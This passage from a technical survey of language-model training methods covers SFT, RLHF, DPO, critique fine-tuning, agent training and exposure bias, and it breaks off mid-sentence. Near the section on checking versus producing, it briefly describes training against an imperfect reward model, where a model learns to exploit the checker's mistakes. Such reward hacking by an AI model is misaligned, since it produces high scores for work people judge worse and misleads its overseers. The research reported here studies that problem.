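On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users vote on answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used these votes as a measure of quality and compared the average log-probabilities that models assigned to popular and unpopular answers. At sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, models trained with RL from human feedback consistently showed a larger gap than a baseline model did. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the RL models were better at distinguishing quality, although they were worse at predicting the text of the answers overall.

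The baseline was a pretrained model further trained on Python code. It hadn't gone through SFT on selected good answers, so the result doesn't isolate what RL adds to SFT.

A larger gap also doesn't mean that more pairs are in the right order. In the same paper, Bai and colleagues explain that their RL models scored higher on a measure of gender bias because RL had concentrated probability on fewer outputs, much as a lower sampling temperature does. On that measure, the RL models behaved much like models without RL at a temperature of about 0.6. That temperature multiplies differences between log-probabilities by roughly 1.7, mostly without changing which answer comes first. Part of the Stack Overflow gap could have the same cause.

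Bai and colleagues counted how often their final RL model assigned the better answer a higher average log-probability. It was less accurate than their best preference models, even though a preference model's scores had guided its training. On comparisons about harmlessness, its accuracy didn't seem to improve at all during training.

### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured likelihood ranking in open models, including several that share a base model but went through different stages of training. It used up to 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The table below gives results for three of these, with likelihood measured as average log-probability. HH-RLHF contains conversations, AlpacaFarm contains instructions with several human votes on each pair, and Synthetic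 Instruct contains model-written answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training after pretraining | HH-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 52.1% | 53.0% | 93.6% |
| Tülu 2 7B | SFT | 51.8% | 53.2% | 94.3% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | SFT, then comparisons | 51.4% | 53.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT, then RL | 52.0% | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 52.9% | 53.2% | 93.5% |
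| Zephyr 7B SFT | SFT | 49.5% | 54.5% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | SFT, then comparisons | 50.9% | 54.3% | 95.1% |

The Tülu and Llama Chat models started from Llama 2, and the Zephyr models from Mistral. With 1,000 examples, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the table does not clearly show that SFT made ranking better or worse. The base models already had high scores on Synthetic Instruct.

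Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models using only the preferred answers, and ranking accuracy didn't increase significantly. They say this is unsurprising, since SFT doesn't compare the preferred answer with the rejected one.

Without averaging by length, all of these models scored about 46% on HH-RLHF, which is worse than guessing. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which tends to lower their total probability. On UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, no model scored above 3.5% even with averaging, while guessing would get about 4.2%.

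The HH-RLHF answers contain usable information about which answer people prefer. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their preference models on helpfulness comparisons, and it gives about 70% for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. The test sets weren't identical, but 70% is far above 52%.

More surprisingly, the models that had learned from comparisons ranked answers no better than the others. The two DPO models were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers without a separate preference model. Its loss measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer since training began, so the loss can fall a long way while the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

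Suppose the rejected answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, and training cuts this to 10 times. With a typical setting of 0.1 for the parameter that controls how strongly the loss responds, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The preferred answer becomes the more likely one only when the loss falls below 0.41. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters this way, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. They calculate that perfect optimisation could have brought Tülu 2 DPO to about 97% on AlpacaFarm, but it reached 53%.

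### What a likelihood ranking measures

These results make it hard to blame SFT for poor rankings. The base models already ranked conversations at close to chance, and training on explicit judgements of quality didn't help. Chen and colleagues say they don't advocate using ranking accuracy to measure how good a model is. During their DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

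The measure is also insensitive to large differences in knowledge. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 49.9% on HH-RLHF, within the margin of error of Llama 2's 52.1%. Results can also depend heavily on how the probabilities are combined. When Chen and colleagues averaged by length, Google's Gemma 7B scored 93.1% on Synthetic Instruct before instruction tuning and 56.6% after it. Without averaging, its score only went from 76.9% to 76.5%, although a real loss of judgement should have shown up under both methods.

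One problem is that likelihood partly reflects how common an answer is, as with "Ask your doctor" in the earlier example. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers in 96 categories, up to eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, although hundreds of other trees would have been correct. Parikh also examined open checkpoints from three post-training pipelines and found that SFT was the largest single step towards the answers most models give, and that later stages changed little.

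SFT evidently changes how a model ranks answers by likelihood, but some of that change reflects which correct answers are common, and this obscures any information about quality.

Researchers can remove some of this distortion. For a set of about 200 comparisons that they wrote themselves, Askell and colleagues scored each answer by

$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer})},$$

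which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. Phrases that are common everywhere get no credit for being common. The choice of this score over average token probability made a significant difference to the results. Larger models did somewhat better on these comparisons even without any training or prompting aimed at good behaviour, and a prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant improved results further.

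The researchers also fine-tuned models on the same 14 conversations. Adding two conversations to the prompt after fine-tuning improved the models' choices, so their weights held some ability to tell the answers apart that the models hadn't shown when given only the question.

The models did best on the comparisons about honesty. Askell and colleagues found this "a bit ironic", since the same models made things up in conversation. A model can assign a higher probability to the honest one of two answers and still write a dishonest answer itself.

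### Judging and explaining in words

None of these measurements involved asking a model which of two answers is better. The closest evidence on how SFT affects a model's stated judgements is about a related skill, explaining its own answers.

In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about algebra, science and logic. The reference answers gave only the text of the correct option. They then prompted the original model and the fine-tuned copies to explain their reasoning before answering, and sampled 16 responses to each question.

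A larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, graded the explanations for coherence, clarity, relevance, depth and factual accuracy. The table shows how often a fine-tuned copy's explanation scored better or worse than the original model's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Questions | Accuracy before SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Explanation better after SFT | Explanation worse after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
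| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 47.1% | 47.7% | 11.3% | 26.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 76.4% | 81.0% | 9.6% | 36.0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 41.4% | 45.2% | 14.7% | 45.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 71.7% | 87.4% | 11.3% | 34.6% |

Accuracy rose on three of the four sets and barely changed on algebra, but the explanations got worse on all four. Villa-Arenas and colleagues suggest that choosing from a list of options doesn't encourage a model to set out its reasoning, so its ability to explain declines as it specialises. Further training on pairs of better and worse explanations recovered much of the loss.

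This shows that SFT on bare answers can weaken a model's explanations, but the model may still recognise a good explanation. The result also depends on a single grading model and on reference answers that left out explanations, the skill being tested. SFT on answers with careful explanations might have improved the model's own.

Askell and colleagues tested whether imitating well-regarded text helps a model learn to judge quality later. They trained a model to imitate highly voted Reddit comments, then trained it on comparisons from other tasks such as summarising. It did about as well as a model that had skipped the Reddit stage. When the Reddit stage also included comparisons between comments, the model needed fewer examples in the second stage.

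A more direct test would take the base, SFT, preference-trained and RL checkpoints of one model family, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, and prompt each one to judge the same pairs of answers. None of the studies above made that comparison, so they don't show whether SFT improves or damages a model's ability to judge or critique answers when prompted.

A base model may continue the text instead of giving a verdict, so an apparent gain from SFT could come only from learning the format. Showing every checkpoint a few worked examples would reduce this problem. Researchers would also need to know whether the SFT data contained critiques, since training on thousands of verdicts would have given the model practice in judging.

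### How literally to take "cannot judge"

A model trained only on good answers can learn to judge quality when the reference answer is itself a verdict, such as whether an action is acceptable. SFT trains that judgement directly, and in Askell and colleagues' experiments it worked about as well as training on comparisons. Such a model can also sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones in a field it knows well. Their code models could pick out working programs by likelihood about as reliably as a trained judge could, though much of that ability probably came from earlier training on code.

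The claim is best supported for open-ended answers that differ by degree, such as summaries and conversational replies. For these, imitation produced much worse rankings than preference modelling on the same data, and SFT on preferred answers left likelihood rankings roughly as they were in the base model. But it would be more accurate to say that SFT adds little ability to rank such answers by likelihood. These results don't show that the model lacks that ability, or that it would fail if asked for its opinion.

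## What does training on comparisons add to demonstrations?

If demonstrations don't teach a model which answers are good, comparisons between answers should help. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on their dataset of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 choices in which labellers picked the better of two summaries. They then used RL to raise an SFT model's scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from the original SFT model.

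People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

Some of this advantage came from length, because RL made the summaries longer and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length lowered the RL models' scores by about 5 percentage points, but a 6.7-billion-parameter RL model still beat the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over an SFT model of the same size.

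The larger reward model's scores reflected more than length. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when an improvement shortened the summary, favouring the better version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

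The researchers also gave the models news articles to summarise. Labellers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| 6.7-billion-parameter model | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, with sample summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT, then RL from comparisons, on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |

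SFT on Reddit summaries transferred poorly to news articles, while the RL model nearly matched a model trained on news. The RL model scored 0.84 points higher than the Reddit SFT model, but its summaries were also 48 characters longer. Quality rose by 0.38 points per 100 extra characters for the SFT model and by 0.87 for the RL model, so length might explain 0.2 to 0.4 points of the gap. Copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23, well above the reference summaries' 5.54.

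A larger weakness in this test of comparisons against demonstrations is that labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, whereas the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equally costly set of good demonstrations. Their result shows that careful comparisons improve on mediocre demonstrations, but good demonstrations might have closed much of the gap.

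### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, avoid this problem by using the same demonstrations for both methods. They train agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions such as clicks or commands. Their method, ACT, works as follows:

1. Take one step from an expert's recording, including the task, the recent history and the expert's next action.
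2. Sample an action from the initial model at the same point, and discard it if it matches the expert's.
3. Show the model both actions in random order and ask it to reason about which is better, then choose.
4. Train it by RL, with a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action. Another permitted action earns at most 0.1, and a badly formatted response loses 0.5. The reasoning gets no grade.
5. Train the model to imitate the expert's actions as usual, optionally followed by RL on the tasks themselves.

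In use, the model writes its next action directly and doesn't see a pair of candidates.

ACT labels the expert's action as the better one in each pair solely because it came from the expert. Nobody checks that it is better, so ACT adds no new human judgements to the demonstrations.

It isn't obvious that this should help. A simpler method would raise the log-probability of the expert's answer and lower that of an answer sampled from the current model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the average update would then be identical to SFT. The pushes on the sampled answers cancel out, because probabilities always add up to one:

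$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Unlike this method, ACT also trains the model to reason about two actions it is shown and then choose between them.

Liu and colleagues tested ACT on household chores described in text (ALFWorld), a simulated shop (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). ALFWorld also has an out-of-distribution set of 134 episodes in unfamiliar set-ups. The tables give success rates in percent, except for ScienceWorld, which is scored from 0 to 100. The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluation runs.

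**Qwen3-8B**

| Training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-OOD | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 50.0 ± 4.8 | 39.3 ± 7.7 | 15.5 ± 0.3 | 18.7 ± 0.3 |
| ACT only | 62.1 ± 7.7 | 59.5 ± 9.2 | 21.5 ± 4.6 | 30.0 ± 2.1 |
| Imitation | 85.7 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 2.8 | 28.0 ± 1.3 | 21.9 ± 2.7 |
| ACT, imitation | 89.8 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 3.8 | 32.0 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 0.2 |
| Imitation, RL | 94.3 ± 1.5 | 90.8 ± 0.7 | 39.5 ± 1.1 | 30.5 ± 0.5 |
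| ACT, imitation, RL | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 42.8 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 0.3 |

**Olmo-3-7B-Instruct**

| Training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-OOD | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 11.9 ± 0.7 | 10.9 ± 2.1 | 12.5 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 4.0 |
| ACT only | 16.9 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 3.7 | 11.5 ± 1.3 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Imitation | 62.6 ± 3.4 | 57.0 ± 9.3 | 12.9 ± 9.0 | 8.1 ± 0.2 |
| ACT, imitation | 74.5 ± 2.2 | 67.4 ± 4.1 | 14.8 ± 7.3 | 10.4 ± 0.9 |
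| Imitation, RL | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 77.1 ± 5.9 | 23.4 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 1.5 |
| ACT, imitation, RL | 87.1 ± 3.1 | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 24.1 ± 0.4 | 21.7 ± 0.6 |

Adding ACT raised the average in every column, but some of the gains are small compared with the spread. On ALFWorld-OOD, Qwen3's rise from 79.85% to 83.58% is five more episodes out of 134. After RL, the difference is one episode. Olmo's rise from 56.97% to 67.41% is 14 episodes, though the imitation result varied by 9.33 points. The spread also does not include variation from retraining the models. The ScienceWorld gains are the clearest, at 11 points for Qwen3 after imitation and 9 for Olmo after RL.

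ACT alone was a poor substitute for demonstrations. On ALFWorld, Olmo succeeded 17% of the time after ACT and 63% after imitation.

On 400 new ALFWorld pairs, the original Qwen3 chose the expert's action 45% of the time and the ACT model 86.5%. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the other action, the figures fell to 2% and 51%. They didn't test a model trained by imitation, so these results don't show how much of the skill imitation alone would have taught.

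### Controls with the same pairs

ACT's gains could come from the extra training or from the pairs, whatever the objective. Liu and colleagues checked both possibilities on Qwen3-8B:

| Training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-OOD | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 3.7 | 31.4 ± 2.6 | 22.0 ± 2.0 |
| Imitation, RL for twice as long | 90.0 ± 2.1 | 89.8 ± 3.5 | 33.4 ± 3.8 | 20.1 ± 1.1 |
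| SFT on the correct choice, imitation, RL | 94.8 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 1.4 | 37.7 ± 1.5 | 30.1 ± 0.2 |
| DPO on the pairs, imitation, RL | 93.6 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 1.5 | 41.4 ± 1.0 | 33.6 ± 0.3 |
| ACT without reasoning, imitation, RL | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 92.5 ± 0.6 | 38.5 ± 2.5 | 28.1 ± 2.3 |
| ACT, imitation, RL | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 42.8 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 0.3 |

The runs in the first two rows make as many passes through the data as ACT does. Longer imitation accounts for nearly all of ACT's gain over plain imitation on WebShop, but for none of it elsewhere. Longer imitation also used less computation than ACT, which samples eight responses to each prompt. Longer RL made every result worse, so ACT's large lead over it isn't very informative. The shorter RL run in the earlier table is a stronger baseline.

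In the third row, the model sees both actions and SFT trains it to write the correct one. This resembles the ethics tasks in the previous section, where copying the right label was equivalent to learning a preference. This method gave the best ALFWorld-OOD result, 92.78% against ACT's 91.54%, but the difference is less than two episodes. On the other three measures, it did about as well as skipping the comparison stage or slightly worse.

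The remaining controls don't isolate a single cause, because their results conflict on whether reasoning was essential. Without its reasoning, ACT showed no benefit on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but DPO, which also used no written reasoning, still achieved more than half of ACT's original benefit on both.

ACT also did less damage to other abilities. After imitation training on ALFWorld data alone, Qwen3's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 51.5% to 44.6%. After ACT alone, it was 53.4%, within the margin of error of the original score. The experts' recordings contain short actions and little reasoning, so imitating them may have weakened the model's tendency to reason through problems.

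### Teaching judgement by imitation

SFT can also use comparisons written out as text. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have an agent try its own alternatives at each step of an expert's recording and observe what happens. The same model then explains in writing why the expert's action was better, and SFT trains it to reproduce that explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shopping task, for example, the explanation might be that a $15 blue shirt fits the customer's $20 budget, while a $30 red one doesn't.

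The researchers call this self-reflection. They also tested a method without any judgement, which trains the model to predict the result of each action before it imitates the expert. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| Task | Imitation | Self-reflection | Predicting results, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| ALFWorld-OOD | 63.3% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.2% | 58.6% |
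| ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 68.0% | 57.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 32.2% | 25.0% |

On ALFWorld and WebShop, learning what actions do helped at least as much as using self-reflection to learn which action was better. Self-reflection did clearly better on ScienceWorld and on TravelPlanner, which involves planning trips under many constraints.

The explanations had to be based on observed results. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, SFT on those explanations cut WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO on the expert's actions and the alternatives reached 53.1%, but training collapsed within tens of updates.

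Liu and colleagues got much worse results from their own version of self-reflection. It barely changed Qwen3's average scores and lowered Olmo's ALFWorld success rate from 62.6% to 42.6%. They conclude that rewarding a correct choice works better than copying a fixed explanation. That conclusion remains uncertain because the two studies used different models and their version may differ from the original in important ways.

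Critique offers a more direct test of whether imitation can teach judgement. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality and had GPT-4o critique each answer. They then trained models to reproduce the critiques. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the prompt contains both a question $x$ and an answer $y$, and the reference is a critique $c$:

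$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

They compared this with three forms of ordinary SFT, each on 50,000 answers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
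| Answers written by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best alternative by 3.5 to 10.4 points. The critiques' length doesn't explain the result, because Qwen2.5-Math still scored 55.2% when trained on shorter ones. It scored 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than with answers written by GPT-4o. It scored 55.1% with critiques of its own answers, nearly as high as with critiques of other answers.

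As with the ethics labels, models can evidently learn from judgements through SFT when the reference answers contain them. GPT-4o made those judgements before training began, so they came from the data. These benchmarks measured how well the models solved problems, not how accurate their critiques were.

### When better demonstrations are enough

If comparisons make up for poor demonstrations, better demonstrations should make comparisons less useful. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), using models in place of human labellers. At the time, developers often fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected comparisons from the stronger GPT-4.

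The researchers ran three pipelines on the same prompts. The first used SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. The second did the same with 10% of the prompts and used the rest for DPO, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. The third used SFT on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 then judged the resulting models on 805 new instructions.

For most base models, SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by training on GPT-4's comparisons raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT alone. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-step training for every base model, even though GPT-4 both made the training comparisons and judged the final outputs. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, adding its comparisons brought little or no further improvement. Experiments with Claude as both teacher and judge gave similar results.

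Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason using a simulation with 100 possible answers, in which a teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between the student's answers reinforces the better ones, but the student almost never produces one as good as the teacher's. SFT trains the student directly on the teacher's answers.

They warn against applying this result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, and they may not put much effort into each answer if they have to write thousands. A model can write a careful answer every time, and comparing two answers may take more compute than writing one, because the model has to read both.

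This fits Stiennon's experiment, which used poor demonstrations and careful comparisons. It also means the case for comparisons is stronger when no better teacher is available, as when a developer is training the strongest model in a field. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that training on pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answers are weak. This supports Askell and colleagues' point that a model can still learn from two poor answers what makes one better.

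*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training signal mathematically. One learner uses SFT on good answers. The other learns a scoring rule from graded answers, then uses it to pick one of $N$ answers written by an unchanged base model (best-of-N selection). Answers are strings of $T$ zeros and ones, and only the final digit has to be right.

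SFT wins if the demonstrations are clean and the learner can represent the rule that produced them. With $n$ training examples and a complexity measure $d$ for the set of rules the learner can represent, the bounds on the error are roughly

$$\text{SFT: } \frac{d \log T}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}N\text{: } \frac{d\, T \log n}{n \log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the lowest chance, across prompts, that the base model answers correctly. For strings of 1,000 digits, $\log T$ is about 7, so SFT can need far fewer examples. The graded answers teach less because each one reveals only whether the end was right, while a demonstration shows every step.

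Best-of-N can outperform SFT if either condition fails. When the learner can't represent the true rule, SFT may select a model that always gets the final digit wrong, even if another available model would always get it right. This happens because SFT counts errors at every position and trains only with correct earlier digits as context. When the demonstrations are noisy, SFT may need a number of examples proportional to $T$, while best-of-N doesn't.

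Best-of-N also needs a base model that is sometimes right. If $\alpha$ is 5%, 100 attempts will include a correct answer 99% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.1%, they will include one only about 10% of the time. More attempts also give an imperfect scoring rule more chances to pick a wrong answer. The cases where SFT fails are constructed examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in language models.

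### When checking is easier than producing

It is still unclear why training a separate reward model helps, because its scores contain no information about human preferences beyond what was in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RL on those scores gives the same result as fitting the language model to the comparisons directly, provided both models can express the same preferences and optimisation is perfect.

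In practice the results differ. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses Stiennon's Reddit task again, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate against the reference summaries was 26.2% after SFT and 49.7% after DPO on human comparisons. In a third run, a reward model trained on those comparisons ranked new summaries from the SFT model, and DPO on the best and worst of them reached a win rate of 56.1%. Both DPO runs used the same settings and number of updates.

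Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the third run hardly helped, so more data doesn't seem to explain the difference. The paper's preferred explanation is that a judge is often simpler than a writer, and so easier to learn from limited data. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must choose the right turn at every junction. RL then searches for answers that the judge scores highly.

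Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about logical arguments, where checking that each step follows is easier than finding the whole chain. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a checker can in principle produce answers by proposing candidates and testing them, so the gap is in how much search this takes. Comparisons are useful in such cases because they take little effort to make and give information about answers that would be hard to demonstrate.

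The gap may be small or absent when there is little to search for. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of France can't easily check the answer "Lyon" from memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier study that found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It argues that facts can still show a gap in other conditions, but also cites cases in which models generate better than they verify.

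Writing the checker can be hard too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging one proposed answer from listing every acceptable answer in advance. Listing answers is itself generation, so a model that judges individual answers well may still write an answer key that omits some acceptable ones.

An imperfect checker also limits what selection can achieve. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave only half the benefit of a perfect one when picking the best of 4,096 answers. Training against a checker can give even worse results, because the model learns to exploit the checker's mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first but then got worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

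## What happens when a model must continue from its own mistakes?

The second complaint about SFT is that models fail in situations unlike those in training. Even when the prompt is familiar, a model can create such a situation by making a mistake and then having to continue from it.

Because of teacher forcing, SFT trains the model to continue only from the reference answer's text, never from its own. Suppose a model solving an equation writes a minus sign where the solution needs a plus. If the reference solutions contain no such mistakes, they don't show how to notice or correct one.

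Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs met this problem long before large language models existed, when they used behaviour cloning, which is training on an expert's recorded actions. For example, a careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver show little about how to steer back from the edge.

### A small error rate over many steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of a learner's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learner, then

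$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ reflects the number of chances to make an error, and the other the number of later steps an error can spoil.

At an error rate of 0.01, the chance of completing a 100-step task without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, if errors are equally likely at every step. The bound on the extra cost is 100, the maximum possible over 100 steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 1.

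These are worst cases. A learner reaches the bound of 100 if it always gets the first step wrong, can never return to the expert's path, and would have made no other mistakes on that path. Its average error rate in the expert's situations is only 1%, yet every step goes badly. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner still never recovers, about 37 of the 100 steps go badly on average.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

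The obvious remedy is to collect the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
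4. Add the expert's answers to the data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

A learner with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If $u$ is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

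Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. They trained a linear controller to copy a person's steering from the screen image. With ordinary imitation, more demonstration laps didn't make the kart fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 data points each, the kart never fell off.

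In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so an ordinary imitator often got stuck when it ended up right against one. DAgger added examples of that situation to the training data, and the learner eventually got past the obstacles.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner used its guess at one letter to help identify the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, since that input also included the image of the next letter.

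### Exposure bias in text

In text generation, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model continues reference text in training but its own text in use, a mismatch that language researchers call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, so the same quadratic worst case applies.

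The measured effect is often much milder than the worst case. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a real passage or one that it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the model's own passages should have become a greater handicap as they got longer. People rated the 20-word continuations from 0 to 5:

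| Length of passage | Quality after real text | Quality after model's text | Consistency after real text | Consistency after model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 words | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 words | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Continuing from the model's own text reduced quality by about 1% and consistency with the passage by about 3%, and these losses did not clearly grow. Shuffling the words of a real passage lowered an automatic quality score more, by 6% to 10%, but the loss shrank as the model wrote more text, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

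Arora and colleagues found that errors accumulated more over longer texts of up to 512 tokens. They compared a small GPT-2 model with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for an ideal writer. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. When the model sampled tokens in the ordinary way, the total was 39% higher than it would have been without accumulation. When it always took the most probable token, the total was 61% higher, and the model tended to repeat itself, in one example writing the same sentence about a broken blockade again and again.

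The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the training mismatch can't be the only cause. Always choosing the most probable option can give poor results even when a model's probabilities are accurate, as in the earlier "Ask your doctor" example.

Both studies used small models that are now obsolete, and neither tested whether answers were correct. A model can become fluent again after a mistake without correcting it. For example, a proof with one wrong step can still read well to the end.

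### When imitation avoids the quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that imitation with the log loss, which is the loss used in SFT, can avoid growth with $T$ altogether. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. With $n$ demonstrations, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

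$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest total reward available in one attempt at the task. The number of steps doesn't appear.

The proof is based on whole attempts instead of single steps. If the learner agrees with the expert throughout an attempt, it earns the same reward, and if it disagrees anywhere, it loses at most $R$. Its expected loss is therefore at most $R$ times the chance of any disagreement. The learner and expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same on the expert's path as on the learner's. A learner that does well on the demonstrations thus also does well on its own attempts.

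In the example with 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one disagreement is 63%. To keep that chance at 63% over 1,000 steps, the learner would need an error rate of 0.1%. A fixed error rate can therefore still do harm on long tasks, but the theorem implies that the same number of demonstrations can be enough to reach the lower rate. One likely reason is that longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from.

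The result depends on several conditions:

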